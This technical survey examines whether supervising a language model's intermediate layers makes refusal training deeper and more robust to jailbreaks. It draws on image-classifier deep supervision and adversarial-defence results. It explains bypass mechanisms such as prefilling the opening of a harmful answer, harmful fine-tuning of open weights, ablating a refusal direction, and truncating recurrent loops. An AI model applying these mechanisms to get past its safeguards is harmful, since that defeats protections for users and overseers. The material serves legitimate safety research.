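# Supervising Intermediate Representations for Safety: Does It Make Refusal Deeper and Harder to Bypass?

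## What does it mean to supervise an intermediate representation, and what would deeper safety be?

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Safety training usually scores only the model's final output. Developers show the model harmful requests and adjust it until its answers decline them. Supervising an intermediate representation means adding a training objective on the internal vectors that pass between layers. Researchers hope that such a model will detect harm throughout its processing, and that its refusals will be harder to bypass than those of a model that has only learned to open its answer with an apology.

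Researchers are interested in deeper safety because ordinary refusals can be bypassed. A jailbreak manipulates the input, or the model itself, to obtain an answer the model would normally refuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, although the best safeguards had come to require longer and more sophisticated attacks. By mid-2026, resistance varied widely between models. When FAR.AI attacked four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost of reliably breaking each one varied more than a hundredfold, and two withstood every attack. These results describe whole products, which may owe some of their resistance to filters placed around the model.

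Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that training on outputs creates internal states of refusal but leaves intact the states that lead to a harmful answer. An attack that gets past the refusal can still reach those states. This diagnosis motivates much of the work on hidden layers.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts one token, appends it to the text, and predicts the next from the longer text. Inside the stack each token has a vector, thousands of numbers long in a large model. The vector at layer l is the token's hidden state, h_l; "activation" and "intermediate representation" are other names for the same thing. Each layer computes an update and adds it:

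h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l)

Here f_l is all of layer l's computation. An attention step first brings in information from earlier tokens, then a small network processes each token separately. After the last layer, an output head converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer adds its result to what is already there, so the final hidden state is the sum of the token's starting vector and all the updates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and point out that information persists in it unless a later layer deletes it. This persistence complicates any measurement made inside a model. If layer 8 adds a component that represents "harmful request", a linear probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property from hidden states) may well find that component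 at layer 30, even if layers 9 to 29 did nothing with it.

Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on an example. For each of the model's weights, the gradient of the loss measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The training algorithm uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. In the simplest form of refusal training, each example pairs a harmful request x with a refusal r, and the loss is −log π(r | x), where π(r | x) is the probability the model assigns to that refusal. More complex methods have the model write its own answers and reward the safe ones.

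In both cases the gradient runs back from the output through every layer, so refusal training does change hidden states. But the loss depends only on the output, not on how the model arrives at it internally. If the training examples all contain the word "bomb", a model that refuses whenever it sees that word can score as well as one that recognizes harm in general.

### Counting successful attacks

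The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Measuring it requires a set of requests, a method of attack, and a judge (a person, a simple text match or another model) that decides whether each answer is harmful.

Two such rates may not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons compare different quantities. For example, one study may allow a single attempt per request, while another counts a success if any of many attempts works. An attack that succeeds in 2% of single attempts succeeds at least once in 50 independent attempts about 64% of the time. The judge can also be wrong, and its error rate can differ between models.

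A low rate also means little if the attacks didn't take the defence into account. In an adaptive evaluation, testers use knowledge of the defence to design their attacks. This is especially important for internal losses, because an attacker who knows which layers a developer trained can target the others.

### A loss at every layer

The methods that supervise hidden layers nearly all fit one formula:

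L_total = L_final + Σ_l λ_l L_l(h_l)

L_final is the ordinary loss at the output. L_l is an auxiliary loss that the developer computes from the hidden state h_l. The weight λ_l sets how strongly the loss at layer l counts, and Σ_l adds up the contributions of all layers. Setting λ_l to zero leaves layer l without a loss of its own, so supervising a few layers differs from supervising all of them only in which weights are above zero. Deep supervision combines the output loss with auxiliary losses at several depths in the same training run. *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* (2022) treats "intermediate supervision" and "auxiliary supervision" as synonyms for deep supervision, and excludes networks that only have several losses at the final layer. By that definition, a model that developers train for both helpfulness and refusal on its output alone has no deep supervision.

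Because gradients flow only backwards, a loss at layer 10 updates the weights of the layers up to 10 and of any classifier attached there. It does not update the weights of layer 11, which may or may not use the improved hidden state.

What L_l measures varies a lot between methods. It can be the error in predicting a label. In *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014) attached a classifier to each hidden layer of an image-recognition network and added its weighted error, which they called a companion loss, to the output loss. For safety, the label would be "harmful" or "harmless", and L_l would be small when a classifier can use h_l to tell the two apart.

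A representation loss gives the hidden state a target position or a region to avoid, without needing a label prediction. Zou and colleagues compare each hidden state with the one the original model produces on the same text. For harmful text, their loss is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, with negative values set to zero, so training turns the new state until it is at a right angle to the old one. For harmless text, the loss is the distance between the two, which keeps the new state close to the old one. Their total loss contains only these terms and no L_final, so it uses the formula's intermediate losses but isn't deep supervision in the strict sense.

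The remaining option is to train intermediate layers to make the model's normal next-token prediction. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) feeds each layer's hidden state into the same output head and scores the resulting prediction. It weights the loss more heavily at later layers because prediction is easier there. Its purpose was speed, since a model that predicts well at layer 20 can skip the remaining layers. The same loss becomes a safety objective when the text to predict is a refusal.

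These losses change the hidden state in different ways. A label loss increases the information about harmfulness in it. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, do nearly the opposite. They push the hidden states of harmful text towards random noise so that the model retains less from which to build a harmful answer. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, distinguish between recognising a hazard, having internal access to harmful goals and means, and selecting a safe response. Label losses act on recognition, Rosati and colleagues' noise acts on access, and early prediction of a refusal acts on the response. A model can recognise hazards well and still retain harmful knowledge, just as a chemist can understand a dangerous procedure and decline to explain it, so "safer inside" can describe quite different models.

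### Three meanings of "deep"

The word "deep" causes more confusion still, because the literature uses it for at least three properties.

Layer depth is how many of the network's layers take part in a safety behaviour. For example, *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that apply one block of weights several times in a row. Whoever runs such a model can save money by stopping after fewer repetitions. If only the last repetitions turn the recognition of harm into a refusal, stopping early removes the refusal.

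Token depth is how far into an answer a safety behaviour stays active. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, who found that safety training concentrates on the first output tokens, illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Split a harmful answer h into its first token h_1 and the rest, h_>1. The probability of the whole answer is a product:

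π(h | x) = π(h_1 | x) × π(h_>1 | x, h_1)

Training can drive the first factor to zero and leave the second at one. The model then never gives the harmful answer when it writes the whole response itself, so it looks perfectly safe in any test that only sends it harmful requests. But an attacker who writes the first token of the harmful answer into the model's response, a technique called prefilling, gets the rest with certainty.

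Tamper resistance is how well a safety behaviour survives later changes to the model's weights. In a typical attack, someone downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on harmful examples. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) measures resistance as a hitting time, the smallest number of training updates after which the loss on the attacker's data falls to a chosen threshold. For a family of attacks, the measure is the hitting time of the fastest one. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "tampering" more broadly, for changes to hidden states as well as weights. It adds the condition that the attack should leave the model's general abilities largely intact, since a model too damaged to be useful poses less of a threat.

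A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Imagine a 32-layer model in which every layer marks a harmful request and pushes towards refusal, but only at the position where the answer begins. This model has very high layer depth, but an attacker can bypass its refusal by prefilling the opening sentence. Generation then resumes after the only position where the layers push towards refusal, so the model completes the answer. Conversely, a model might return to refusing at any point in an answer but rely on only its last two layers to do so.

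The 2026 paper shows that removing harmful information from a model's layers does not guarantee that harmful fine-tuning becomes harder. The 2024 paper on representation noising, which has the same first author, defines "depth" as the degree to which training has removed harmful information across all layers, and credits this depth with making harmful fine-tuning harder. The counterexample in the 2026 paper puts a linear layer, Z = Wφ(x) + b, on top of the features φ(x) that a pretrained model computes from an input. If W is set to zero, Z is identical for every input, so no classifier can read anything about the request from it. But φ(x) is unchanged, and it alone determines how Z responds to a change in W. Fine-tuning can therefore use the same features as before, and in a special case it restores the lost ability in a single step.

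### Robust representation or refusal shortcuts?

If a developer adds safety losses at many layers and training brings every one of them close to zero, the model could have learned one of two things.

In the hopeful case, the trained model has a robust harm representation, meaning internal information that a request or answer is harmful. This information is general enough to cover cases outside the training data, present in many places, and connected to refusal. Alternatively, the model may have a collection of refusal shortcuts, which are simple signals that satisfy the objective on the training data without any general recognition of harm. For example, if the harmful examples come from a benchmark of curt commands and the harmless ones from polite chat logs, a classifier at layer 3 can separate them by tone.

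We can't tell which account is right from a low loss at every layer. Lee and colleagues proved that once the features at one hidden layer satisfy its companion loss, the layers above can satisfy theirs trivially, by copying those features upwards and reusing the same classifier. This is even easier in a language model, because the residual stream carries information upwards by default, so a single crude signal from layer 3 could in principle satisfy twenty label losses above it.

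The accounts predict different results in new situations. If the internal losses covered weapons and fraud and the test concerns stalking, a robust harm representation should extend to stalking, while shortcuts should help only where stalking requests happen to resemble the training examples. The results should be compared with those of the same model trained on the same data through its output alone. Pretraining already teaches a model a good deal about harm, so refusals that extend to new situations may not come from the internal losses.

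Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones test for over-refusal. "How do I kill a frozen program?" shares a verb with requests that a model should refuse. A model with a robust representation should answer it, while one that relies on surface cues should tend to over-refuse, and should also miss harmful requests in bland wording. The refusal rate on harmless requests means little by itself, since a model that never refuses anything gets a perfect score. Azizi and colleagues instead use a refusal gap, which is the share of harmful requests the model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses, so a model that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that refuses nothing.

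The last prediction is about what happens when a model loses one internal signal. Researchers can find a refusal direction, a direction in hidden-state space whose strength drives the model to refuse, and delete it as the model runs. The deletion should weaken refusal only somewhat if many layers hold independent evidence of harm and each can trigger a refusal, but refusal should collapse if all the layers depend on one copied signal. This test is harder to interpret than the others. A model with twenty separate shortcuts, one per layer, could look robust because it can lose any one of them and still refuse. Recognition of harm and refusal can also separate inside a model, as *HARC* (2026) describes for late layers, so a model with an excellent harm representation may still depend on a single path from recognising harm to refusing. Deleting that path would make the model comply even though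 a probe would still classify the request as harmful.

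## How does an extra loss in the middle of a network change the features it reaches?

An auxiliary loss at layer 10 doesn't replace the output loss for the layers below it. Both losses act on those layers at once, and training follows their sum. If a loss's "push" on a hidden state h is the direction that would lower that loss fastest, then

push_total(h) = push_final(h) + λ × push_aux(h)

where λ is the weight of the auxiliary loss. This is the ordinary rule that the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and it holds equally for the weights that produce h.

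Suppose the hidden state holds only two features of a request. The coarse feature tracks alarming vocabulary and the fine one tracks what the user intends to do. The output loss pushes them by (0.1, 0.6), because the later layers can do much more with intent than with vocabulary. A simple classifier at layer 10 pushes them by (0.9, −0.2), because vocabulary already predicts its label well and the intent feature, only half-computed at this depth, mostly adds noise. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is what training does:

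| λ | Push on coarse feature | Push on fine feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3.7 | −0.2 |

At λ = 1 both features still grow, though the fine one grows more slowly than it would under the output loss alone. At λ = 3 the two losses' effects on the fine feature cancel, and above that, for example at λ = 4, training suppresses it.

Several moderately weighted losses can do the same damage as one heavily weighted loss. If four classifiers sit above an early layer, each with λ = 1 and each pushing that layer by (0.9, −0.2), the total is again (3.7, −0.2). The earliest layers are the most exposed because they receive gradients from every loss above them. *M2R2* (2025) describes the same problem in models that can stop at several depths, where each exit sends its own gradient to the weights below it and training becomes unstable when these gradients conflict.

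The balance between the extra loss and the output loss also shifts during training. With the usual classification loss, the gradient from the extra loss shrinks in proportion to the probability that the classifier still gives to wrong answers. The gradient is about a fiftieth as large when the classifier is 99% sure of the right label as when it is 50% sure. An easy label therefore shapes the features early and has little effect later. The output loss may then be able to rebuild what the label suppressed, but only if its gradient reaches that layer.

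### The original case for deep supervision

Researchers first adopted deep supervision to solve a problem that has since largely gone away. Lee, Xie and colleagues recall in *Beyond the Final Layer*, a 2025 retrospective on their work, that in 2013 it was unclear how to train much deeper networks. One obstacle was the vanishing gradient. The gradient has to pass back through every later layer to reach an early one, and each layer multiplies it by some factor. If seven layers each multiply it by 0.1, only a ten-millionth of it remains. The gradient from a loss in the middle of the network passes through fewer layers on its way to the early ones.

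Lee and colleagues also wanted early features to be more discriminative, meaning better at separating the classes, and the contribution of each hidden layer to be easier to see. They hoped the features would be more robust too, which others later tested by attacking image classifiers.

Around the same time, *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) presented GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network with two small auxiliary networks that acted as classifiers at intermediate layers. The designers gave the classifiers' losses a weight of 0.3 and discarded both classifiers after training. In the toy example, a weight of 0.3 gives a push of (0.37, 0.54), so the output loss still has the main influence on the fine feature.

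Wang, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision*, used gradient sizes to decide where to put the extra loss. They trained a network with eight convolutional layers for a few iterations, measured the average gradient at each layer, and found that it almost vanished at the fourth. They attached one auxiliary classifier there, and gradients in the first four layers became much larger. The weight on the auxiliary loss started at 0.3 and decayed towards zero, so by the end the network was training on its original objective.

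On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the network with the extra loss had an error of 33.8%, compared with 34.7% for a network with the same structure that started from the weights of a shallower one. Starting from those weights was the usual workaround at the time, but training took about a day longer. On Places, a collection of scenes, accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points on one set of images and 1.9 on another.

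GoogLeNet's auxiliary classifiers added even less. *Interflow* (2021) puts their contribution at about 0.5% in accuracy on ImageNet and notes that one classifier did almost as well as two. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) also gives evidence against the original explanation, that the classifiers work by getting gradients to the early layers. This should have sped up the start of training, but networks with and without the classifiers progressed almost identically until both were already accurate. The network with them became slightly more accurate only near the end, and removing the lower of the two classifiers did not harm the final result. The paper concludes that the classifiers act as regularisers, which means they discourage the network from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

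Sun, Yao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy* that designers of image classifiers rarely used auxiliary classifiers by then. Newer architectures, such as the ResNet, trained well without them. Each ResNet block adds its output to a running sum, much as a transformer layer does.

### When an early classifier damages the final one

An extra loss can harm a network that already trains well. In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) wanted networks that could save computation by classifying easy images at an early layer. To test how an early exit affects the network, they attached a single intermediate classifier to a ResNet and trained it jointly with the final classifier, weighting the two losses equally. They repeated this at six evenly spaced positions, using CIFAR-100, a dataset of small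 images in 100 classes.

The intermediate classifier reduced the ResNet's final accuracy by up to 7%, and the drop was larger when the classifier was placed earlier. Huang and colleagues suggest that the early classifier improves the features for its own immediate use but removes information that the later layers need, as in the toy example.

They ran the same test on a DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers side by side. The harm was much smaller, and the final accuracy hardly depended on where the intermediate classifier was placed. If one layer discards a detail to suit the nearby classifier, later layers can still get it from an earlier one.

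A transformer is closer to the ResNet than to the DenseNet because all its layers write into the same residual stream, where one layer's output can cancel or crowd out another's. The ResNet had a running sum too, and it didn't prevent the damage. But the 7% figure shouldn't be applied to language models, because a ResNet also shrinks the image between layers, and its early layers process only small patches, which makes them poorly suited to identifying the object.

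The effect also depends on the classifier's complexity. When Sun and colleagues attached simple classifiers to two intermediate positions of an 18-layer ResNet, its accuracy on ImageNet fell by 1.17 points. With more complex classifiers, built from the same blocks as the network, accuracy rose by 0.60 points. It rose by 2.38 points when they also trained all the classifiers to match one another's predictions. A simple classifier can only succeed if the hidden state is already in a form it can use, so its loss pushes the hidden state into that form. A more complex classifier can do part of the conversion itself.

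Lin, Ji and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *A Closer Look at Branch Classifiers of Multi-exit Architectures*. They trained a small converter to turn the hidden features of a network with extra classifiers into those of the same network without those classifiers, then fed the result into the remaining layers of the unmodified network. If accuracy fell, the extra classifiers had disturbed the features. For a fixed total computation, the disturbance was smallest when the early classifiers were complex and the late ones were simple.

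### Training each part in isolation

In all of these experiments, the early layers still received a push from the final loss. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) removed that push in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*. They cut a 32-layer ResNet into modules, gave each module its own classifier, and stopped gradients at the module boundaries, so the first module learned only from its own classifier. In the toy example, the early layers would receive only the push of (0.9, −0.2), without the output loss's 0.6 for the fine feature.

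The modules were trained in isolation to save memory. The task was to classify the small images in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The network misclassified 7.37% of test images with the usual end-to-end training. The table gives the error for isolated modules trained with three kinds of local loss.

| Number of modules | Simple classifier | Larger classifier | InfoPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.30% | 8.69% | 7.76% |
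| 4 | 16.07% | 11.48% | 8.58% |
| 8 | 21.19% | 14.17% | 11.13% |
| 16 | 24.59% | 16.21% | 12.75% |

The error more than tripled with simple classifiers and 16 modules. To find out why, Wang and colleagues froze the trained networks and took two kinds of measurements at every layer.

They first trained a linear classifier on each layer's features. In the isolated networks, the features of the first module or two were much easier to separate into classes than the ordinary network's early features, but later modules hardly improved on them. The ordinary network's features improved steadily, most of all in the later layers, and ended up easier to separate. Deep supervision did make the early features more discriminative, as intended, but the network as a whole was still much worse.

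The researchers also estimated how much information each layer retained about the image and its class. They did this by training a decoder to reconstruct the image from the layer's features, and by training a new convolutional network to classify the image from the same features. In the ordinary network, information about the image declined gradually with depth while information about the class stayed constant, as the network discarded details such as the background and kept what was useful for classification. In the isolated networks, both kinds of information collapsed within the first few modules.

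Features can become easier to classify while containing less information about the class. A linear classifier measures how much of that information is easy to extract, while the new network measures how much can still be extracted with more processing. Suppose a photograph shows a cat whose outline looks like a dog's. A shallow module can sort most animals by outline, and its loss doesn't train it to preserve the faint texture that would settle this case, because it can't yet use texture. The next module receives only the first module's output, so if the texture is gone, later processing can't recover it. Making the isolated networks deeper barely helped, which fits this account.

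The remedy, called InfoPro for "information propagation", rewards a module for preserving information it can't yet use. Let I(h, x) be the information that the hidden state h holds about the input x, and I(h, y) the information it holds about the label y. The ideal loss would preserve everything about x except what is irrelevant to the label. Since nobody can compute the irrelevant part directly, Wang and colleagues derived an upper bound and minimised that:

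L = −λ₁ I(h, x) − λ₂ I(h, y)

In practice, the first term becomes the error of a small decoder that reconstructs the image, and the second becomes either a classification loss or a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images in the same class. The "larger classifier" column of the table uses the classification loss with λ₁ set to zero.

With 16 modules, InfoPro roughly halved the error, from 24.59% to 12.75%. Tests with eight modules showed that the better classifier and the reconstruction both contributed. Either change alone cut the error from 21.19% to between 14% and 16%, and both together cut it to 11.13%. The early module did best with a small weight on the label, and the later one with a larger weight. With only two modules, InfoPro slightly outperformed end-to-end training on ImageNet, with an error of 21.85% against 22.03% for a 101-layer ResNet, so local losses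 aren't harmful in themselves.

These results come from isolated modules, which are an extreme case. In ordinary deep supervision, the output loss still reaches every layer and can preserve the features the output depends on, as it does in the toy example at λ = 1. The experiment by Huang and colleagues is therefore a better guide to how much damage a joint loss does. The isolated modules show the mechanism more clearly. They also show why an easily readable label at an early layer is not enough to measure success, since that layer may have discarded information that later layers need to get hard cases right.

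### Next-token prediction at intermediate layers

In language models, the most direct test is to train intermediate layers to predict the next token, as LayerSkip does. The middle layers of a normal model do this very badly. Elhoushi and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. When they stopped a 32-layer Llama 2 model after layer 16 and applied the output head, its perplexity on Wikipedia was 1,900. Further training with LayerSkip lowered this to 8.12, while perplexity at the last layer went from 4.32 to 4.30.

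The extra loss changed the middle layers greatly but, by this measure, barely changed the final prediction. However, the model's final accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 46.0% to 43.1%. For the newer Llama 3 8B, it fell from 66.5% to 60.5% even though perplexity on Wikipedia improved, which shows that average prediction quality can hide a loss of specific abilities.

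The auxiliary losses should not be blamed for all of that drop, because the LayerSkip models differed from Meta's released models in other ways. They had additional training on different data (419 billion tokens for Llama 3), and LayerSkip also skips layers at random during training. The effect was milder when the amount of training was equal. Models trained from scratch on 26 billion tokens with LayerSkip did slightly worse on some tasks and better on others. In a narrow fine-tuning task, turning requests into structured commands, accuracy halfway through a 24-layer model rose from 0% to 77%, while accuracy at the last layer fell by about three points.

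LayerSkip reports that applying all the losses at every step slowed training and reduced the accuracy of the last layer. The weighting formula helps explain why. Later layers get more weight than earlier ones, but there are so many layers that, with the settings for the 32-layer Llama 2 model, the output loss would have only about 11% of the total weight if every loss were on at once. LayerSkip therefore rotates the losses, so that only about one layer in eight has one at any step. If the output loss stays on throughout, this raises its share to roughly half.

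Shared weights make the conflict worse. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) examined versions of Google's Gemma models that apply the same block of weights repeatedly. Training the intermediate passes jointly with the last one significantly degraded the final output, even when the intermediate losses had small coefficients. Finishing the main training first and training the early exits afterwards preserved the final output.

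*Telescopic Language Models* (2026) protects the final layer by including the full model's loss in every training step. Each step also adds one loss at a randomly chosen depth, with equal weight and the same next-token target. Because there is only one extra loss, the first layer receives gradients from two losses per step, rather than the 32 it would receive if each of 32 layers had its own loss at full weight. The resulting model gives usable predictions at every depth, and they improve smoothly with depth.

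### Usable middle layers without an extra loss

Like an auxiliary loss, layer dropout can make the middle of a language model useful on its own, but it uses only the loss at the output. It skips whole layers at random during training, so the remaining layers have to work without them.

Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, tested layer dropout, which skips layers during training, in more than 2,400 training runs. Earlier attempts with large language models had reduced accuracy. The best recipe skipped later layers more often than earlier ones and reduced the skipping to zero over the course of training. For a model with 906 million parameters, the loss on held-out text was 1.953 without dropout, 1.951 with a schedule that saved 5% of the computation, and 1.955 with one that saved 10%. Saving 20% raised the loss more noticeably, to 1.983.

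Stopping even one layer early made predictions significantly worse in the models without dropout, but the models with this kind of dropout could lose several of their last layers with little effect. This benefit remained even though the schedule had switched dropout off by the end of training.

The timing of the skipping made a large difference. At the same 20% saving, increasing the skipping over time raised the loss by 7% compared with no dropout, while decreasing it raised the loss by only 1.6%. The 2015 image networks also phased out their auxiliary loss. With both the decreasing schedule and the image networks, the last part of training used only the output loss. Safety training usually comes at the end of a model's training, so a safety loss in the middle layers won't be followed by a period of training on the output loss alone unless developers plan one.

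Layer dropout offers another way to try to deepen safety without a label at every layer. It keeps a single objective at the output and trains the network to meet it even when some layers are dropped. However, none of these experiments tested refusal.

### Targets for the hidden state itself

Other pretraining research gives the hidden state a target vector, as the representation losses in safety work do. In *NITP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that next-token prediction does not fully determine hidden states, because many different vectors lead to the same prediction. They observed that the final hidden states of different tokens drift into a narrow range of directions during normal training. They add a loss that trains the final hidden state at each position to predict the vector that an early layer of the same model computes for the next token. This loss is based on the angle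 between the predicted and target vectors.

This loss raised a nine-billion-parameter model's average score across 13 benchmarks from 40.27 to 42.94. Scores improved at every model size tested, from half a billion parameters up, and the best weight was around λ = 1.

Zhang and colleagues' control experiments are more revealing for safety. When they changed the target from the next token's early vector to the current token's, the added loss fell to about 0.03, close to perfect. But the model's average score on five benchmarks dropped to 18.75, compared with 21.10 for a model with no added loss and 23.58 for one trained on the original next-token target. The current token's early vector is already in the residual stream, so the model can match it without learning to predict anything.

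Another control pushed the hidden states of different tokens apart. It gave no improvement (20.79), so the benefit came from the target's content rather than from constraining the geometry.

*NITP* applied its loss at the final hidden state, and some evidence supports this choice. *SimReg* (2026) tested a loss based on the similarity between token representations, applying it at different depths of a one-billion-parameter model. The loss brought negligible gains at intermediate layers, and applying it only at the last layer was enough. The paper's explanation is that a hidden state in the middle of the network blends information from many earlier tokens, so it doesn't correspond neatly to any one word. That may be less of an obstacle for a safety label, which concerns the whole request.

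### Does more room reduce the conflict?

The coarse and fine features in the toy example compete because the classifier treats the fine one as noise. A wider network has more numbers in each hidden state, so a layer might have room for both. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, tested whether width helps when layers train in isolation. They trained small image networks one layer at a time, freezing each layer before starting the next, and compared them with identical networks trained end to end. They used no labels in training and measured accuracy with a simple classifier that looked up the most similar images.

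Widening the four-layer network 32-fold raised the layer-by-layer version's accuracy by 14.76 points and the end-to-end version's by 7.97, so the layer-by-layer version overtook the end-to-end one. This happened partly because the end-to-end network got worse late in training. In one run, it peaked at 77.43% and finished at 75.39%, while the layer-by-layer network reached 78.29% and stayed near there. Widening an eight-layer network 16-fold raised the layer-by-layer version's accuracy by 12.01 points but barely changed the end-to-end version's, and the two finished with nearly equal accuracy.

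This is encouraging for language models, whose hidden states have thousands of dimensions. But these were shallow networks without a residual stream, so the result may not extend to dozens of layers. The closest evidence in language models is mixed. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained models of 125 million and 400 million parameters in two or four separate blocks, each with its own next-token loss. Replacing the small auxiliary network on each block with a transformer-based one closed between 22% and 41% of the gap, but the pattern of short-sighted training remained. The stronger auxiliary seems to have made the existing features easier to read without changing what the blocks learned.

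The same paper also tested training blocks to predict the token after next as well as the next token. This helped slightly when only the first block had the additional target, and hurt when every block did. The proposed reason is that an early block has many layers above it to use broad information about the future, while a late block has few, and there the harder target mainly competes with next-token prediction.

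### What this predicts for a safety label

LayerSkip's losses train every layer to predict the same next token, so the gradients from the middle and the output conflict mainly over how early in the network that prediction should form. A safety label is a different and much coarser target. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey up to about 17 bits, and the model gets such a target at every position. A label of "harmful" or "harmless" conveys at most one bit for a whole request.

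The image experiments suggest that training on a harmfulness label will readily make harmfulness easier to read from the supervised layers. A linear probe on those layers should become very accurate, especially if the auxiliary classifier was also linear. We would expect this whether or not the model had learned anything new about harm, so the probe's accuracy is weak evidence of a better representation.

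The extra loss may weaken finer distinctions, such as whether someone asking about a poison is a novelist, a worried parent or a poisoner, because training a layer on the label alone does not reward preserving them. The output loss can protect these distinctions, but only if the training examples require them. If safety fine-tuning uses only blatant attacks and perfectly ordinary requests, intent adds no useful information beyond vocabulary at the output either, and the output loss's push on the fine feature drops from 0.6 to roughly zero. Since the auxiliary push is −0.2, any positive λ then suppresses the feature. The damage might not show up in perplexity or general benchmarks, but it should show up in tests for over-refusal and for harmful requests in bland wording.

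Developers can reduce this risk by including borderline requests in the training data, keeping the label's weight low in early layers, or adding a term that preserves existing information. The circuit-breaker loss already has a term similar to InfoPro's reconstruction term, which keeps the hidden states of harmless text close to those of the original model. This term protects only the kinds of harmless text that developers include in training.

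A modest label loss could also do very little. Pretrained models may already separate most harmful requests from harmless ones, in which case the classifier soon becomes confident and its gradient shrinks. If the layers above the classifier did not already use this information, only the output loss can train them to use it.

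## Did supervising hidden layers make image classifiers harder to fool?

The inventors of deep supervision hoped it would make features more robust, and by 2019 other researchers were building defences for image classifiers on that idea. These defences are the closest precedent for internal safety losses in language models. Outside researchers have had years to attack the defences with full access to the classifiers.

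An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person still sees the same object. The attacker adds a change δ to an image x so that the classifier mislabels x + δ, without moving any pixel value by more than a limit ε. In the tests described here, ε is usually 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can shift by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, because a better attack might fool the classifier more often.

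Most attacks use gradients to change the pixels in whatever direction raises the loss. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats a simple step:

x ← P(x + η × sign(∇L))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, η is the step size, and P clips any pixel change that exceeds the limit. The best-established defence is adversarial training, which generates such images during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly.

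### Pulling the classes apart

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, blamed adversarial examples on crowding. If the features of cats and dogs lie close together inside the network, a tiny change to the pixels can carry an image from one group to the other. Their remedy, the prototype conformity loss, gives each class a prototype, a learned vector at the centre of that class's region. For an image with features f and correct class y, out of k classes, the loss is

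L_PC = ‖f − w_y‖² − (1/(k − 1)) Σ_(j≠y) (‖f − w_j‖² + ‖w_y − w_j‖²)

where w_j is the prototype of class j. The first term pulls the image towards its own prototype. The terms with a minus sign push it away from the other prototypes, and push the prototypes away from one another. (This is the form in a longer version of the paper. The original used plain distances, without the squares.)

Mustafa and colleagues applied the loss at three depths of a 110-layer ResNet. At each depth, a small branch converts the features into a shorter vector, and training applies both this loss and an ordinary classification loss to that vector. The method is therefore deep supervision with a label loss and a representation loss at the same layers.

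The first results looked good. On CIFAR-10, the PGD attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 92.15% to zero. With the new loss, accuracy was 89.55% on unaltered images and 31.10% under attack, according to the code repository. The longer version of the paper, *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2020), reported accuracy under attack as high as 46.7%.

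In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) then tested the defence with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning. A classifier counts as robust on an image only if all four fail. Three of the attacks use gradients, including two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help the attack. They list the defence's reported robust accuracy as 32.32%, which AutoAttack reduced to 0.28%, or 28 of the 10,000 test images.

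Mustafa and colleagues also trained versions that combined their loss with adversarial training, and Croce and Hein do not say which version of the publicly available network they attacked. It was probably the plain version, because its accuracy on unaltered images was 89.16%, close to the 89.55% that the repository lists for the loss without mentioning adversarial training. Croce and Hein (2020) also warn in *AutoAttack*, the documentation of their code, that reported figures may come from a different network trained with the same defence, so the fall from 32.32% may not have been measured on a single network. The 0.28% doesn't depend on that comparison. It probably measures the hidden-layer losses on their own, and it is not evidence about the versions with adversarial training.

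An argument in the longer paper helps explain the failure. Let λ be the furthest that an allowed change to the pixels can move an image's features from the centre of the region they can reach. If images of different classes stay more than 2λ apart, their regions can't overlap and no attack can succeed. The geometry is sound, but the loss only rewards large distances between classes and does nothing to keep λ small.

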